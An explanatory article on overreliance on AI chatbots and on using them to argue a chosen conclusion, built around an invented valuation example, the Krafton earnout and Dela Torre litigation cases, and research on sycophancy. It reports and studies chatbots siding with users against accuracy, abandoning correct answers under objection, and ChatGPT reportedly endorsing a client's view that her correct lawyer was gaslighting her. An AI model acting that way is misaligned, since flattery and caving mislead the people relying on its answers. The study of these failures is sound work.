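# Overreliance on AI chatbots in professional decisions, and using them to argue a conclusion already chosen

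## What overreliance is, and how it differs from arguing backwards from a conclusion

A chatbot is a conversational program built on a large language model, which generates text in reply to a user's message. Professionals first used chatbots for drafting and summarising, but many now also ask them for judgments, such as whether a contract allows a dismissal or how much a company is worth. Their clients ask the same questions, sometimes to check the professional's advice. A person may trust an answer more than it deserves, which researchers call overreliance. Or a person may have already decided and want the chatbot only to supply arguments for that decision. The two faults look alike from outside because both can result in a mistaken decision supported by several paragraphs of chatbot-written reasoning. But they have different causes, and a remedy for one may not correct the other.

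### How a chatbot produces an answer

The model inside a chatbot has learned from very large quantities of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes a reply by predicting a token, adding it to the conversation and predicting again. Developers refine the model further using people's ratings of its replies, and many products let it search the web or run calculations while it responds. Much of the result is right, often because the most likely continuation of a sentence is also the true one. But the model can produce a likely sentence without checking it against a record, and readers can't tell from the prose whether any checking took place, because a statement about a company's debts reads just as smoothly when no filing supports it.

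People learn to take fluency as a sign of work, because a human adviser who writes four well-ordered pages has usually spent hours on them. One of the hazards of chatbots listed in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) is users' habit of mistaking fluency and length for accuracy. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that citations, orderly structure and an assertive tone make chatbots sound like experts, and that chatbots state fabricated claims as confidently as sound ones.

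Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured part of this effect in a controlled experiment with 308 people. Participants relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether the answers were correct or incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the reply gave sources they could check, or when its explanation contained inconsistencies they could notice.

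### What counts as overreliance

Overreliance means relying on a chatbot's output more than its accuracy warrants, especially by accepting it when it is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Ibrahim and colleagues also include handing over decisions that people should have made themselves, and they stress that overreliance is a behavior rather than a feeling like trust. A junior doctor who distrusts the tool but copies its diagnosis to save time is therefore also overrelying on it.

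Automation bias, an older term, is the tendency to defer to automated advice of any kind. Ibrahim and colleagues count it among the mental mechanisms that can lead to overreliance. The opposite of overreliance is underreliance, in which a user ignores good advice and loses its benefit.

Deferring to a chatbot is sensible when it knows more than its user, which makes overreliance hard to study. For *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) therefore chose questions that their model almost always answered wrongly, about small visual details in films. Participants could always decline to answer. In the experiment that also recorded confidence, with no money at stake, people without AI declined 17 per cent of the time and were right 28 per cent of the time. People who could consult the model declined 1 per cent of the time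 and were right 10 per cent of the time, yet their average confidence rating was 75.9, compared with 29.6 for those without AI. Because the researchers picked questions the model would get wrong, the results don't show how often chatbots mislead people in general, and film trivia is very different from professional work. But the experiment does reproduce the situation in which overreliance most easily arises, where people have no firm answer of their own and can get one from a chatbot.

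### One wrong valuation, reached in two ways

Suppose an analyst must value a small software company for a client who wants to buy it. The company earns £7.5 million a year. Similar companies have recently sold for about nine times their yearly earnings, which suggests a price of about £67.5 million, but the analyst reports £90 million.

She may be new to the sector, with no figure in mind. She asks a chatbot what multiple of earnings such a company should sell for. It answers twelve, with a tidy paragraph about subscription revenue, and she multiplies the company's earnings by twelve. This is overreliance because she uses the chatbot's figure without checking it. If a colleague had shown her the list of recent sales, she would have had no reason to resist it.

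Or the analyst may have told the client a month ago that the company was worth £90 million, when it earned £10 million and nine times earnings was a reasonable valuation. The client's finance director has since found that £2.5 million of those earnings came from a single contract, now ended. The analyst asks the chatbot why the company is still worth £90 million. The chatbot suggests valuing it at twelve times earnings because of its subscription revenue. The finance director replies that subscribers can cancel at a month's notice. The analyst asks the chatbot again and gets a paragraph on the company's patents. She is arguing backwards from a predetermined conclusion, because she settled on the figure before examining the new evidence and is now looking for support. Continuing to ask for arguments after evidence or competent advice has refuted the position is repeated argument generation.

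The usual definitions of overreliance fit this behaviour badly. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* cites a definition from earlier research that applies only when the person "would have made a better choice on their own". The analyst defending her figure had the wrong number before she opened the chat, so an experiment that counted how often people abandon a right answer for a wrong one would not count her case. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe overreliance as typically unintentional, whereas she deliberately sought support for her figure.

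Defending a figure can still turn into overreliance. The analyst wanted the paragraph on patents to help her defend her figure. It values the patents at £22 million, which happens to close nearly all of the gap, but she does not know how to value a patent. A week later she is quoting the number to her own team as something she has learned. She has accepted a claim she could not assess, just as the newcomer did with the multiple of twelve.

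Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe how this can happen even to a careful reader. They study sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to favour the user's stated or implied view at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a user states a hypothesis and the chatbot generates examples to fit it. If she takes those examples for a fair sample of the world, it is rational for her to grow more confident with each one, even though none brings her closer to the truth. This can happen without any bias on her part if she is mistaken about where the examples came from. An analyst who remembers what she asked for can discount the reply accordingly, but this is harder after a week and several drafts.

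### Why a person defends a position

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished this wish from the wish for an accurate answer. People who want accuracy use the beliefs and rules of inference that seem most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion use those most likely to yield it. Kunda argued that people still cannot believe whatever they like, because they draw the desired conclusion only if they can build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They do not notice that they are consulting only part of what they know, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to. Kunda called this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase adopted from earlier researchers.

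A chatbot could weaken Kunda's limit on wishful belief, which is that people can keep a belief they want only as long as they can find respectable reasons for it. Kunda was describing a search through a person's own memory, which eventually turns up nothing more. Working alone, the analyst might have thought of the subscription revenue, failed to think of anything else, and given up the conclusion she wanted. A search engine would have helped her somewhat, but as Batista and Griffiths point out, it can only select from what already exists, while a language model generates content on demand. If a chatbot can always produce another reason, people should be able to keep more of the beliefs they want. This is an inference from a theory decades older than chatbots, and it would need experiments of its own.

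Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and trust evidence that fits what one already believes. It overlaps with motivated reasoning but can operate without any wish for a particular answer. Nickerson's (1998) research review, *Confirmation Bias*, found it even among people with no stake in the answer. A standard demonstration is a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1960, in which participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and must discover the rule behind them by proposing further triplets. Those who guess "successive even numbers" typically propose more successive even numbers, hear each time that the triplet fits, and never learn that the rule was numbers of increasing size. Asking "Why is this company worth £90 million?" is the same kind of test, because it seeks only answers that fit the valuation. Nickerson also describes a study in which participants could give reasons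 against their own view when explicitly asked, but were not inclined to do so unprompted.

Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing course of action because of what one has already invested. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played managers making an investment. They committed the most further money when they had made the original choice themselves and it had turned out badly. *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981) describes how this can become a cycle, since a person who has suffered a setback can often hope to recover the loss by committing more to the same course. *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making* (Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman, 1984) reports that researchers suspected a need for justification drove the behaviour.

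Staw's original result has not held up well. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one later attempt with mixed results and one that failed, in which 365 participants put more money into the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. Responsibility for a bad decision may therefore lead a person to commit further, but nobody should assume that it has in a given case. The analyst has put in no money, but she has given the client her word, and each memo defending the £90 million figure adds to what she would have to retract.

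### Advocacy and inquiry

Asking for one side's best arguments is often proper. Advocacy means making the best case for an assigned side, unlike inquiry, which tries to find out which side is right. Nickerson illustrates deliberate case-building with the prosecutor and the defence lawyer, who each gather evidence for one party and have not agreed to weigh all of it impartially. A lawyer may ask a chatbot for the strongest case for a client, as she might ask a junior colleague, and a banker acting for the seller of a company may ask for the strongest case for a high price.

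The lawyer's mistake is to conclude from the chatbot's case that her client is in the right. She asked for the best arguments on one side, so the chatbot was likely to produce a presentable set whatever the merits. To advise her client on whether to sue or settle, she needs an answer that gives the other party's case equal attention.

Courts guard against one-sidedness with an opposing lawyer and a judge, but a chat has neither unless the user brings them in. One-sided arguments also appeal to people. In research Nickerson cites, many people rated them above two-sided ones. In a mock trial he describes, participants who used the evidence selectively to build a single account of events were more confident in their decisions than those who tried to weigh both sides. People can also build a case without realising it. Nickerson reserves the term "confirmation bias" mainly for this, and admits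 that deliberate and unwitting selection are hard to tell apart in practice.

### From a fixed position to a decision

When the whole pattern plays out with a chatbot, it has six steps.

1. **A fixed position.** The user has decided, and has often told someone.
2. **An adverse answer.** A person, a source or the chatbot gives a reply that counts against the position.
3. **A new request.** The user turns to the chatbot for a way to defend or carry out the decision, as the chief executive of the games publisher Krafton did after being told no.
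4. **A new argument.** The chatbot generates one, usually fluent and to the point.
5. **Higher confidence.** The user counts the argument as a further reason to believe, although it exists only because the user asked for it.
6. **Action.** The user signs, sues, dismisses someone or pays.

The steps from the adverse answer to higher confidence can repeat many times before anyone acts. They can also stop if a chatbot replies that the finance director is right, which gives the analyst a second adverse answer. Asking again is not a fault in itself. Experts make mistakes, and a careful person seeks another opinion to find out whether the first was sound. Asking again becomes a problem when the person will accept only an answer that supports the conclusion they have already chosen.

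The rise in confidence matters a lot. An analyst who sends the client an argument she knows is weak is acting badly, but she still knows roughly what the company is worth and can back down before any money is paid. Once she believes the argument, the finance director is the only person who still has £67.5 million in mind, and she has stopped asking the finance director.

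## Two people who asked a chatbot after being told no

The analyst with the £90 million valuation is invented, but two real people did something similar in 2025. Changhan Kim, chief executive of the South Korean games publisher Krafton, wanted to avoid a payment his company had agreed to make. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim and wanted to reopen it. Each was told by someone who knew the facts that the plan would not work, and each then turned to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The evidence about Kim is much better, because a judge established the facts of his case after a trial with 1,538 exhibits, while almost everything known about Dela Torre's chats comes from the insurance company on the other side of her lawsuits.

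### Krafton and the $250 million earnout

In October 2021 Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater survival game Subnautica, for $500 million. It promised up to $250 million more as an earnout, a payment the sellers receive if the company does well after the sale. Will (2026), a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, set out the terms in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*. Krafton owed nothing until the studio's revenue over its best four consecutive quarters passed $69.8 million. It then owed $3.12 for each dollar above that, so it would owe the full $250 million if revenue reached about $150 million.

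A buyer in that position can save money by holding back the seller's next game. The contract therefore let the studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its manager, Ted Gill, decide when to release games, as long as at least one of them still worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for cause, which meant serious misconduct such as intentional dishonesty.

By May 2025 the studio was preparing to release Subnautica 2 in early access that August, selling players an unfinished version that they would help to improve. Krafton's finance team forecast an earnout of $191.8 million in its base case and $242.2 million at best, while Krafton's own analysis valued the whole studio at only about $93.5 million. Kim had led the purchase, thought Krafton had overpaid, and feared that handing over the earnout would make him look like a "pushover". He asked Cleveland whether there was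 any need to rush the release. A week later some Krafton executives declared the game not ready, although Krafton's creative director favoured releasing it that year. Another employee told a colleague he was starting to think people wanted excuses not to pay.

Kim first got adverse answers from Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development. Around 1 June she told him that the game was not in such bad shape, which would make its quality debatable in any lawsuit. On 2 June she warned him that even if Krafton dismissed the three managers for cause, it would very probably still owe the earnout once the game hit its sales target. Dismissing them would also invite a lawsuit and damage Krafton's reputation. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which answered that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". He passed this on to Park, complained that under such a contract Krafton could "only be dragged around",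 and asked her to contact the Legal Department.

Kim deleted that chat, so nobody can check how he worded the question or whether he argued with the reply. He told Park that "now" ChatGPT "starts to answer" in this way, which may mean that earlier replies had been more encouraging, but one line in a hurried message is weak evidence. Any account in which he "pushed further" until the chatbot gave in goes beyond what the judge found. Gioino (2026) wrote in *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million* that Kim "didn't call his lawyers" and opened ChatGPT instead, but Will found that he had brought in the Legal Department by the end of May.

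Better evidence survives of what he asked for next. At ChatGPT's suggestion he formed a task force called Project X, which was to negotiate a deal on the earnout or else take over the studio. He then asked ChatGPT what to do if the talks failed, and it produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", which he sent to Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations. The plan advised Krafton to:

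- present the dispute to the public as a defence of quality and of fans' trust
- lock down the right to publish the studio's games, and access to its code
- prepare legal memoranda and keep a log of all communications
- offer key staff money to stay, and line up replacements for those who left
- combine pressure with incentives, so that moderates inside the studio would push for a compromise.

Over the next month Krafton followed most of this advice. On 10 June it sent the founders a legal letter demanding that they resume leading the game's development. On 12 June it posted a message to fans on the studio's own websites, falsely stating that the founders were considering an invitation to return. Kim had suggested that ChatGPT draft the message. Krafton also took control of the studio's publishing account on Steam, the largest shop for its PC games, which left the studio with no practical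 way to release Subnautica 2. When the talks stalled, Yoon wrote to Kim on 27 June that a takeover might be easier, and Kim replied, "Set a date." On 1 July Krafton dismissed Cleveland, McGuire and Gill. The only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early.

Kim's conduct only partly matches the six steps from a fixed position to a decision. Nothing in the judge's findings suggests that he came to believe Krafton owed nothing. He seems to have accepted that the contract was against him and asked for a way around it, so ChatGPT gave him a plan, whereas the analyst got an argument. There is also no sign that he grew more confident. The idea of dismissing the managers did not come from the chatbot, since Park's warning of 2 June was already about dismissals. Companies fought over earnouts long before chatbots existed, and Krafton might have done much the same without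 one.

After the sellers sued on 10 July, Krafton soon stopped using the state of the game to justify the dismissals. It claimed instead that the founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement and that all three managers had downloaded large quantities of company files. Will rejected both reasons. Krafton had known about the founders' smaller roles for weeks or months before it dismissed them. The mend-the-hold doctrine bars a party whose first reason fails from replacing it with another that it knew about all along and chose not to use. Krafton learned of the downloads only after the dismissals, and Will called the downloads wrong. But she found that the managers had been trying to protect the studio's work. She did not believe that Krafton would have dismissed them over the downloads, and said it "went searching for a pretext".

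ChatGPT's plan had recommended preparing legal materials, and in June Krafton collected evidence of Cleveland's film projects, which it later used to argue that he had abandoned his job. The judge did not find that ChatGPT had devised the new reasons, though, and a company with several law firms could have produced a second argument without a chatbot when the first one failed. The mend-the-hold doctrine, which holds parties to a lawsuit to the reasons they gave when they acted, exists because parties were already changing their reasons before chatbots.

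On 16 March 2026 the judge ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill and restore his control over the release. She also extended the earnout period by 258 days, the time he had been shut out, and left the question of whether Krafton owed damages to a second phase of the case. The parties settled before that phase was decided. Subnautica 2 came out in early access in May and sold more than four million copies, according to Engadget's *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again*. Under the settlement, announced at the start of July, Krafton will pay bonuses to everyone at the studio, and Gill has left again, this time by agreement. Gill told Bloomberg that the developers would receive significantly more than they had been promised under the original deal, which Krafton had tried to escape. Krafton did not disclose the terms (문, 2026, *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*).

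### Dela Torre and the closed lawsuit

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) told Dela Torre's story in a complaint it filed against OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026. Some of the insurer's allegations rest on court records, but no court has tested those about her conversations with ChatGPT.

In 2019, Nippon Life approved Dela Torre's claim for disability benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. It stopped paying in November 2021, and she sued. They settled in January 2024. She accepted a payment and gave up every claim connected with her policy, and the court dismissed her lawsuit with prejudice, meaning she could not bring it again.

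A year later, Dela Torre regretted the settlement. On 3 January 2025 she wrote to her lawyer, Kevin Probst, that it rested on errors and missing documents and that she wanted to challenge it. He replied on 7 January that there had been no such errors, that she had signed away her claims, and that the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted", or manipulated into doubting her own judgment. According to the insurer, ChatGPT replied that the letter invalidated her feelings, dismissed her perspective and deflected responsibility, and that this was gaslighting. She then fired her lawyers.

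She asked about Probst's behaviour, and the answer could not tell her whether he was right about the law, since a lawyer can write a cold letter and still be correct. Whether she could undo the settlement depended on what she had signed and on the court's rules, and she would have learned more by asking a second lawyer to read the agreement. But the insurer only paraphrases the exchange and cites no record of it. The reply may have included cautions that the insurer left out, or Dela Torre may have told ChatGPT other things about Probst that made the charge more plausible.

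She then asked ChatGPT how to cancel the settlement and reopen her lawsuit. It drafted a motion under Rule 60(b), a federal rule that lets courts reopen closed cases on limited grounds. The motion argued that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, and that she had received the agreement late and found terms in it she had not known about. These arguments were not absurd. Dela Torre, representing herself, filed the motion on 22 January and kept filing papers while she waited for the court to decide. Although the case had been closed for a year, one of the papers was a subpoena that gave the insurer five days to hand over its surveillance records.

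The court gave her a second no on 13 February 2025. It refused to reopen the case, ruled that the settlement was valid, and held that her "second thoughts" were no reason to undo it. The day before, she had started another lawsuit against two other companies, Davies Life & Health and Allsup. On 10 March she used ChatGPT to add Nippon Life to that lawsuit, with claims that, according to the insurer, she had already given up. Dozens of filings followed, one of which cited a case that does not exist. In another she conceded that the settlement was "final and enforceable", but she continued the lawsuit.

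Reports disagree about how much she filed because some count only one of the two lawsuits. Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* lists 30 papers from the first lawsuit, all filed after the motion to reopen it. They are 21 motions, eight notices and statements, and a subpoena. The National Law Review's figure of "44+" comes from the second lawsuit, in which Nippon Life Insurance Company of America counts 44 motions, memoranda and similar papers, as well as 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a court to accept a fact without proof. One paper appears in both of Nippon's counts, so the total is 57 for the second lawsuit and 87 for the two together. That total leaves out the motion to reopen and the complaints that began and amended the second lawsuit.

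The insurer alleges that ChatGPT wrote or helped to write all of the filings. Much of its evidence is stylistic, such as the phrasing, the layout, and small icons of thumbtacks and scales of justice that also appear in ChatGPT's replies. Dela Torre described ChatGPT to the court as a tool for people without lawyers, so she probably used it heavily. But a resemblance in style can't prove that she used it for every filing.

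### The dispute over who is liable

Nippon Life wants OpenAI to pay about $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, helping her abuse the court process, and practising law in Illinois without a licence.

To win on the first claim, the insurer must show, among other things, that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally caused the breach. The insurer argues that OpenAI knew because Dela Torre had described the settlement to ChatGPT. A court may well refuse to accept that a company knows whatever its customers type into its program. Another difficulty is that, by the insurer's own dates, Dela Torre told Probst on 3 January that she wanted to challenge the settlement. That was four days before she uploaded his letter, so ChatGPT can at most have strengthened a wish she already had.

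The insurer's argument about the volume of filings is stronger. It argues that a person with no legal training and injured hands could not have kept up that pace without ChatGPT, and she plausibly filed so much because each new argument took so little effort. This supports the claim about abuse of process, which also helps the insurer because, as the National Law Review notes, the court could uphold it without deciding whether a chatbot can practise law.

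OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reported on 20 May that OpenAI says the insurer should direct its complaint at people who misuse ChatGPT. According to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, the company argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do so, and that it was up to the judge hearing her cases to decide whether her arguments were appropriate. OpenAI added that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice, and that the tool widens access to the courts.

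Part of this defence is strong. A judge did examine her motion and refuse it, which is how courts are supposed to deal with bad arguments, and many people with good claims can't afford a lawyer. But Dela Torre did have lawyers, and if the insurer's account is right, ChatGPT's reply helped to persuade her to dismiss them. The judge's refusal also didn't repay the insurer for the expense of answering her. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* accepts that the legal system fails many of the people it is meant to protect, but argues that OpenAI met their need with a product it had not designed to do so safely. On that view, this is a product liability case. The court would have to decide whether OpenAI sold something unsafe, and could leave aside whether software can act as a lawyer.

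Law360 listed no ruling on OpenAI's motion in mid-June 2026. Unless a later decision has settled the matter, the insurer's claims remain undecided.

### What the cases have in common, and how they differ

Kim and Dela Torre had both decided what they wanted before they opened ChatGPT, and both had received a sound warning from someone whose job was to give it. Both later asked the chatbot questions that took their goal for granted. Kim asked what to do if there was no deal, and Dela Torre asked how to reopen her case. Both also acknowledged the obstacle in writing, Kim by complaining to Park that the contract tied Krafton's hands and Dela Torre by conceding that her settlement was final. If those statements were sincere, both knew about the obstacle when they went ahead. ChatGPT gave them a way to continue despite the warnings.

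The chatbot played a different part in each case. In the only known reply from Kim's deleted chat, it agreed with Park, and Kim may have honestly wanted to know whether she was right. ChatGPT's reported reply to Dela Torre turned her against the adviser who was right. Kim also had colleagues and lawyers around him throughout, and any of the many people needed to carry out his plan could have objected, as Park did. After Dela Torre dismissed her lawyers, nobody had to approve a filing before it reached the court. She was also the weaker party, a former claimant with little money facing an insurance company, while Kim was trying to keep a large sum from people his company had promised to pay.

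These two cases cannot show how often people behave like this. Both became public because they ended in litigation that put the use of a chatbot on record. A manager who asks ChatGPT about a contract, gets the same answer as his lawyers and pays what he owes will not appear in a court opinion. A client who gets a better settlement because a chatbot spotted a real mistake in her lawyer's letter usually will not appear in one either. Calculating the rate would require knowing how many people consult a chatbot after being told no and how many of them then drop the idea, and court records contain neither number.

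## How a chatbot comes to side with the person asking

Dela Torre asked ChatGPT whether her lawyer was gaslighting her, and Kim asked it what to do if the talks failed. Neither asked whether the plan itself was a mistake. A chatbot gains nothing from a reopened lawsuit or an unpaid earnout, so if its answer favors the user, the cause has to be the wording of the question, the model's training, or what the user writes back after a disappointing first answer.

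### How the wording invites an answer

The analyst defending her £90 million valuation could put her problem to a chatbot in three ways:

- "This company earns £7.5 million a year after losing a large contract. Similar companies have sold for about nine times earnings. What is it worth?"
- "I valued this company at £90 million. It has since lost a contract, but I think the figure still holds. Do you agree?"
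- "Give me the strongest arguments that this company is still worth £90 million."

In the neutral question, she gives facts but no preferred figure, so the chatbot will most likely calculate a value near £67.5 million. The leaning question shows which answer she hopes for and omits the size of the lost contract and the prices of similar companies, which the chatbot would need to disagree with her. In the request for arguments, she doesn't ask what the company is worth, so a reply that defended £67.5 million wouldn't do what she asked.

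People often unintentionally word their searches in ways that favour what they already believe. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran 21 studies with 9,906 people, mostly using search engines. In one study, 713 people each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about and wrote a search term for it. People who already thought it healthy tended to write terms about benefits, and people who thought it harmful tended to write terms about risks. The correlation between belief and search term was 0.34. Only 8 per cent said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, and leaving them out barely changed the result. On six topics that the researchers chose, such as crime rates and bitcoin, the link was weaker and most search terms did not lean either way.

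The researchers then told 1,658 people which search term to use, for example "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". After people read the Google results, their opinions differed in the direction of their assigned term on all six topics. Another group saw identical results under different search terms, and their opinions did not differ, so the effect came from what people read and not from the wording of the search term. Leung and Urminsky repeated the test with replies from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). Opinions again differed in the direction of the question, by about half a standard deviation on three of the four topics, even though the replies acknowledged the opposing view.

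GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and these participants read a single reply and could not follow up. Wording also explains only part of why beliefs persist. When Leung and Urminsky assigned everyone the same balanced search term about caffeine, people's earlier beliefs still strongly predicted their later ones, only somewhat less than when people chose their own terms. But the studies show that a slanted question can come from someone who honestly wants to know, which makes the slant hard to notice.

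Small changes in phrasing can also affect how readily a model agrees with the user. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found that models agreed with a wrong answer more often after "I believe" than after "They believe". *SyPS* (2026), a test of how much phrasing changes sycophancy, includes a wording that weighs against the user's view, in which the user mentions that some people think it may be wrong. In *SWAY* (2026), the instruction "Do not be sycophantic" left some models' sycophancy unchanged or made it worse, while having the model consider both the user's assumption and its opposite brought sycophancy close to zero in most models.

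### Finding text and writing it to order

A search worded to favor one conclusion can still turn up evidence against it. If an analyst searches for reasons to value a company at twelve times earnings, she will get articles about other companies, and some will probably warn her about lost contracts. A chatbot can instead write a new paragraph supporting her figure for her own company as soon as she asks.

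Batista and Griffiths tested how examples made to fit a guess affect people's beliefs. They adapted Wason's 2-4-6 task, changing the rule so that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and received another triplet from a chatbot. When the triplets came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5 per cent of people found the rule. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose the triplets without instructions on how to do so, 5.9 per cent did. The share was similar, at 8.4 per cent, when the chatbot was instructed to confirm every guess.

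GPT-5.1 had not been told to agree with anyone. However, a chatbot told to contradict each guess raised the success rate only to 14.1 per cent, so the random list may have helped for reasons besides its neutrality. A number puzzle is also far simpler than a valuation, where the analyst can consult recent sales and ask for counterexamples.

### How human ratings can reward agreement

Wording can influence an answer only if the model has learned to respond to it. Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and then use supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on example requests paired with good replies. In the next stage, preference training, raters pick the better of two replies to the same request. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring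 replies, without letting it drift too far from the model they started with.

Raters can unintentionally teach a chatbot to agree with users. A rater who holds a mistaken belief may honestly judge a reply that shares it to be better, especially if checking would take an hour. Sharma and colleagues made the early case for this explanation in 2023. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) summarises their findings: even a weakly expressed belief could move a chatbot toward agreement, and both human raters and the models trained on their choices often preferred a sycophantic reply to a truthful correction. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) adds that the data came from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots. Replies that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred.

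A modest preference among raters can become a strong habit in the chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of preference training.) In a common version of the method, the probability that raters prefer reply A to reply B depends on the difference between the two scores, r:

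P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose that raters choose the agreeing reply over the correcting one 60 per cent of the time. The reward model can match that by scoring the agreeing reply about 0.41 higher. Preference training then multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by e^(β × 0.41), where β is how hard the developers push toward high scores. If the chatbot originally gave the two replies equally often, it will agree 60 per cent of the time when β is 1, and 88 per cent of the time when β is 5. This example is simplified to two possible replies, but it shows how a chatbot can come to favour agreement more strongly than its raters did.

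Training that amplifies what raters prefer would make a chatbot more candid if they preferred correction. It also has little effect if the model almost never agreed with false beliefs to begin with. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward models often scored agreement higher than correction, and that the difference in scores predicted which way the chatbot's behaviour shifted.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that it called "noticeably more sycophantic" (quoted in *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026). Shapira and colleagues cite accounts that traced such failures to training that gave too much weight to users' short-term preferences. Developers may also have a commercial reason to keep replies pleasant, but such training can make a chatbot sycophantic without one.

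### Where in training the habit begins

Preference training may be blamed for more sycophancy than it causes. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. They measured whether the models gave up correct answers, echoed the user's opinions, and protected the user's self-image when giving personal advice. After supervised fine-tuning, and before any training on raters' preferences, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

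The example replies used in fine-tuning are one likely source of a chatbot's tendency to side with the person asking. The fine-tuning data was many times larger than the preference data, and it contained all the datasets that most strongly activated the models' internal pattern for sycophancy. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training text may matter more than raters' preferences.

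Their evidence doesn't rule out the older explanation, though. In all three models' preference data, the preferred replies tended to be more sycophantic than the rejected ones, as Sharma and colleagues would expect. Other chatbots that had been through preference training had also written much of the fine-tuning text, so raters' preferences could have influenced the models that way. The findings also may not hold for the far larger models behind commercial chatbots.

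The word "sycophancy" may cover two different habits. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of small open models on multiple-choice questions. Every model that had only been through pretraining already shifted toward an answer that someone in the question claimed was right, and it shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Models may reasonably learn this from human writing, where a specialist's answer is usually a clue to the right one.

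Backing down under an objection followed a different pattern. When a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every version with later training dropped its answer more often. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that pretrained models often backed down. They used stronger objections and graded free-form replies, so the two results may not contradict each other, but the origin of the habit remains unsettled. If Yao and colleagues are right, the model learned to follow the analyst's leaning question from ordinary text and to yield to her later objection while being trained as an assistant, so developers could correct one tendency without correcting the other.

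### What happens when the user objects

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) measured how often chatbots back down when a user disagrees. They asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro mathematical and medical questions, then disputed the answers with increasingly strong objections, from a plain "I think you are wrong" to an invented citation. The chatbots shifted toward the user's position in 58.2 per cent of cases.

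That figure sounds worse than it is, because the simulated user was often right. The chatbot moved to a correct answer in 43.5 per cent of cases and to a wrong one in 14.7 per cent. But the 14.7 per cent is a share of all cases, including those in which the chatbot was wrong from the start, so the chatbots must have abandoned a larger share of the answers they initially got right. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of 1.2 million medical trials, avoids this problem by measuring backing down only in conversations where the first answer was correct.

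Wang and colleagues measured the effect of a user stating a wrong belief before the model answered. They gave seven open models of roughly seven billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose that answer 63.7 per cent of the time on average, with a range from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor made almost no difference.

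To see how this happened, the researchers estimated which answer a Llama model favoured at each layer. The correct answer pulled ahead in the middle and later layers when the user's opinion was left out, but it never gained a clear lead when the opinion was included, so the model did not reach the right answer and then replace it with the user's. The average of 63.7 per cent should be treated with some caution because it includes questions that the models would have got wrong anyway, the models could reply only with a letter, and none of them was a commercial chatbot.

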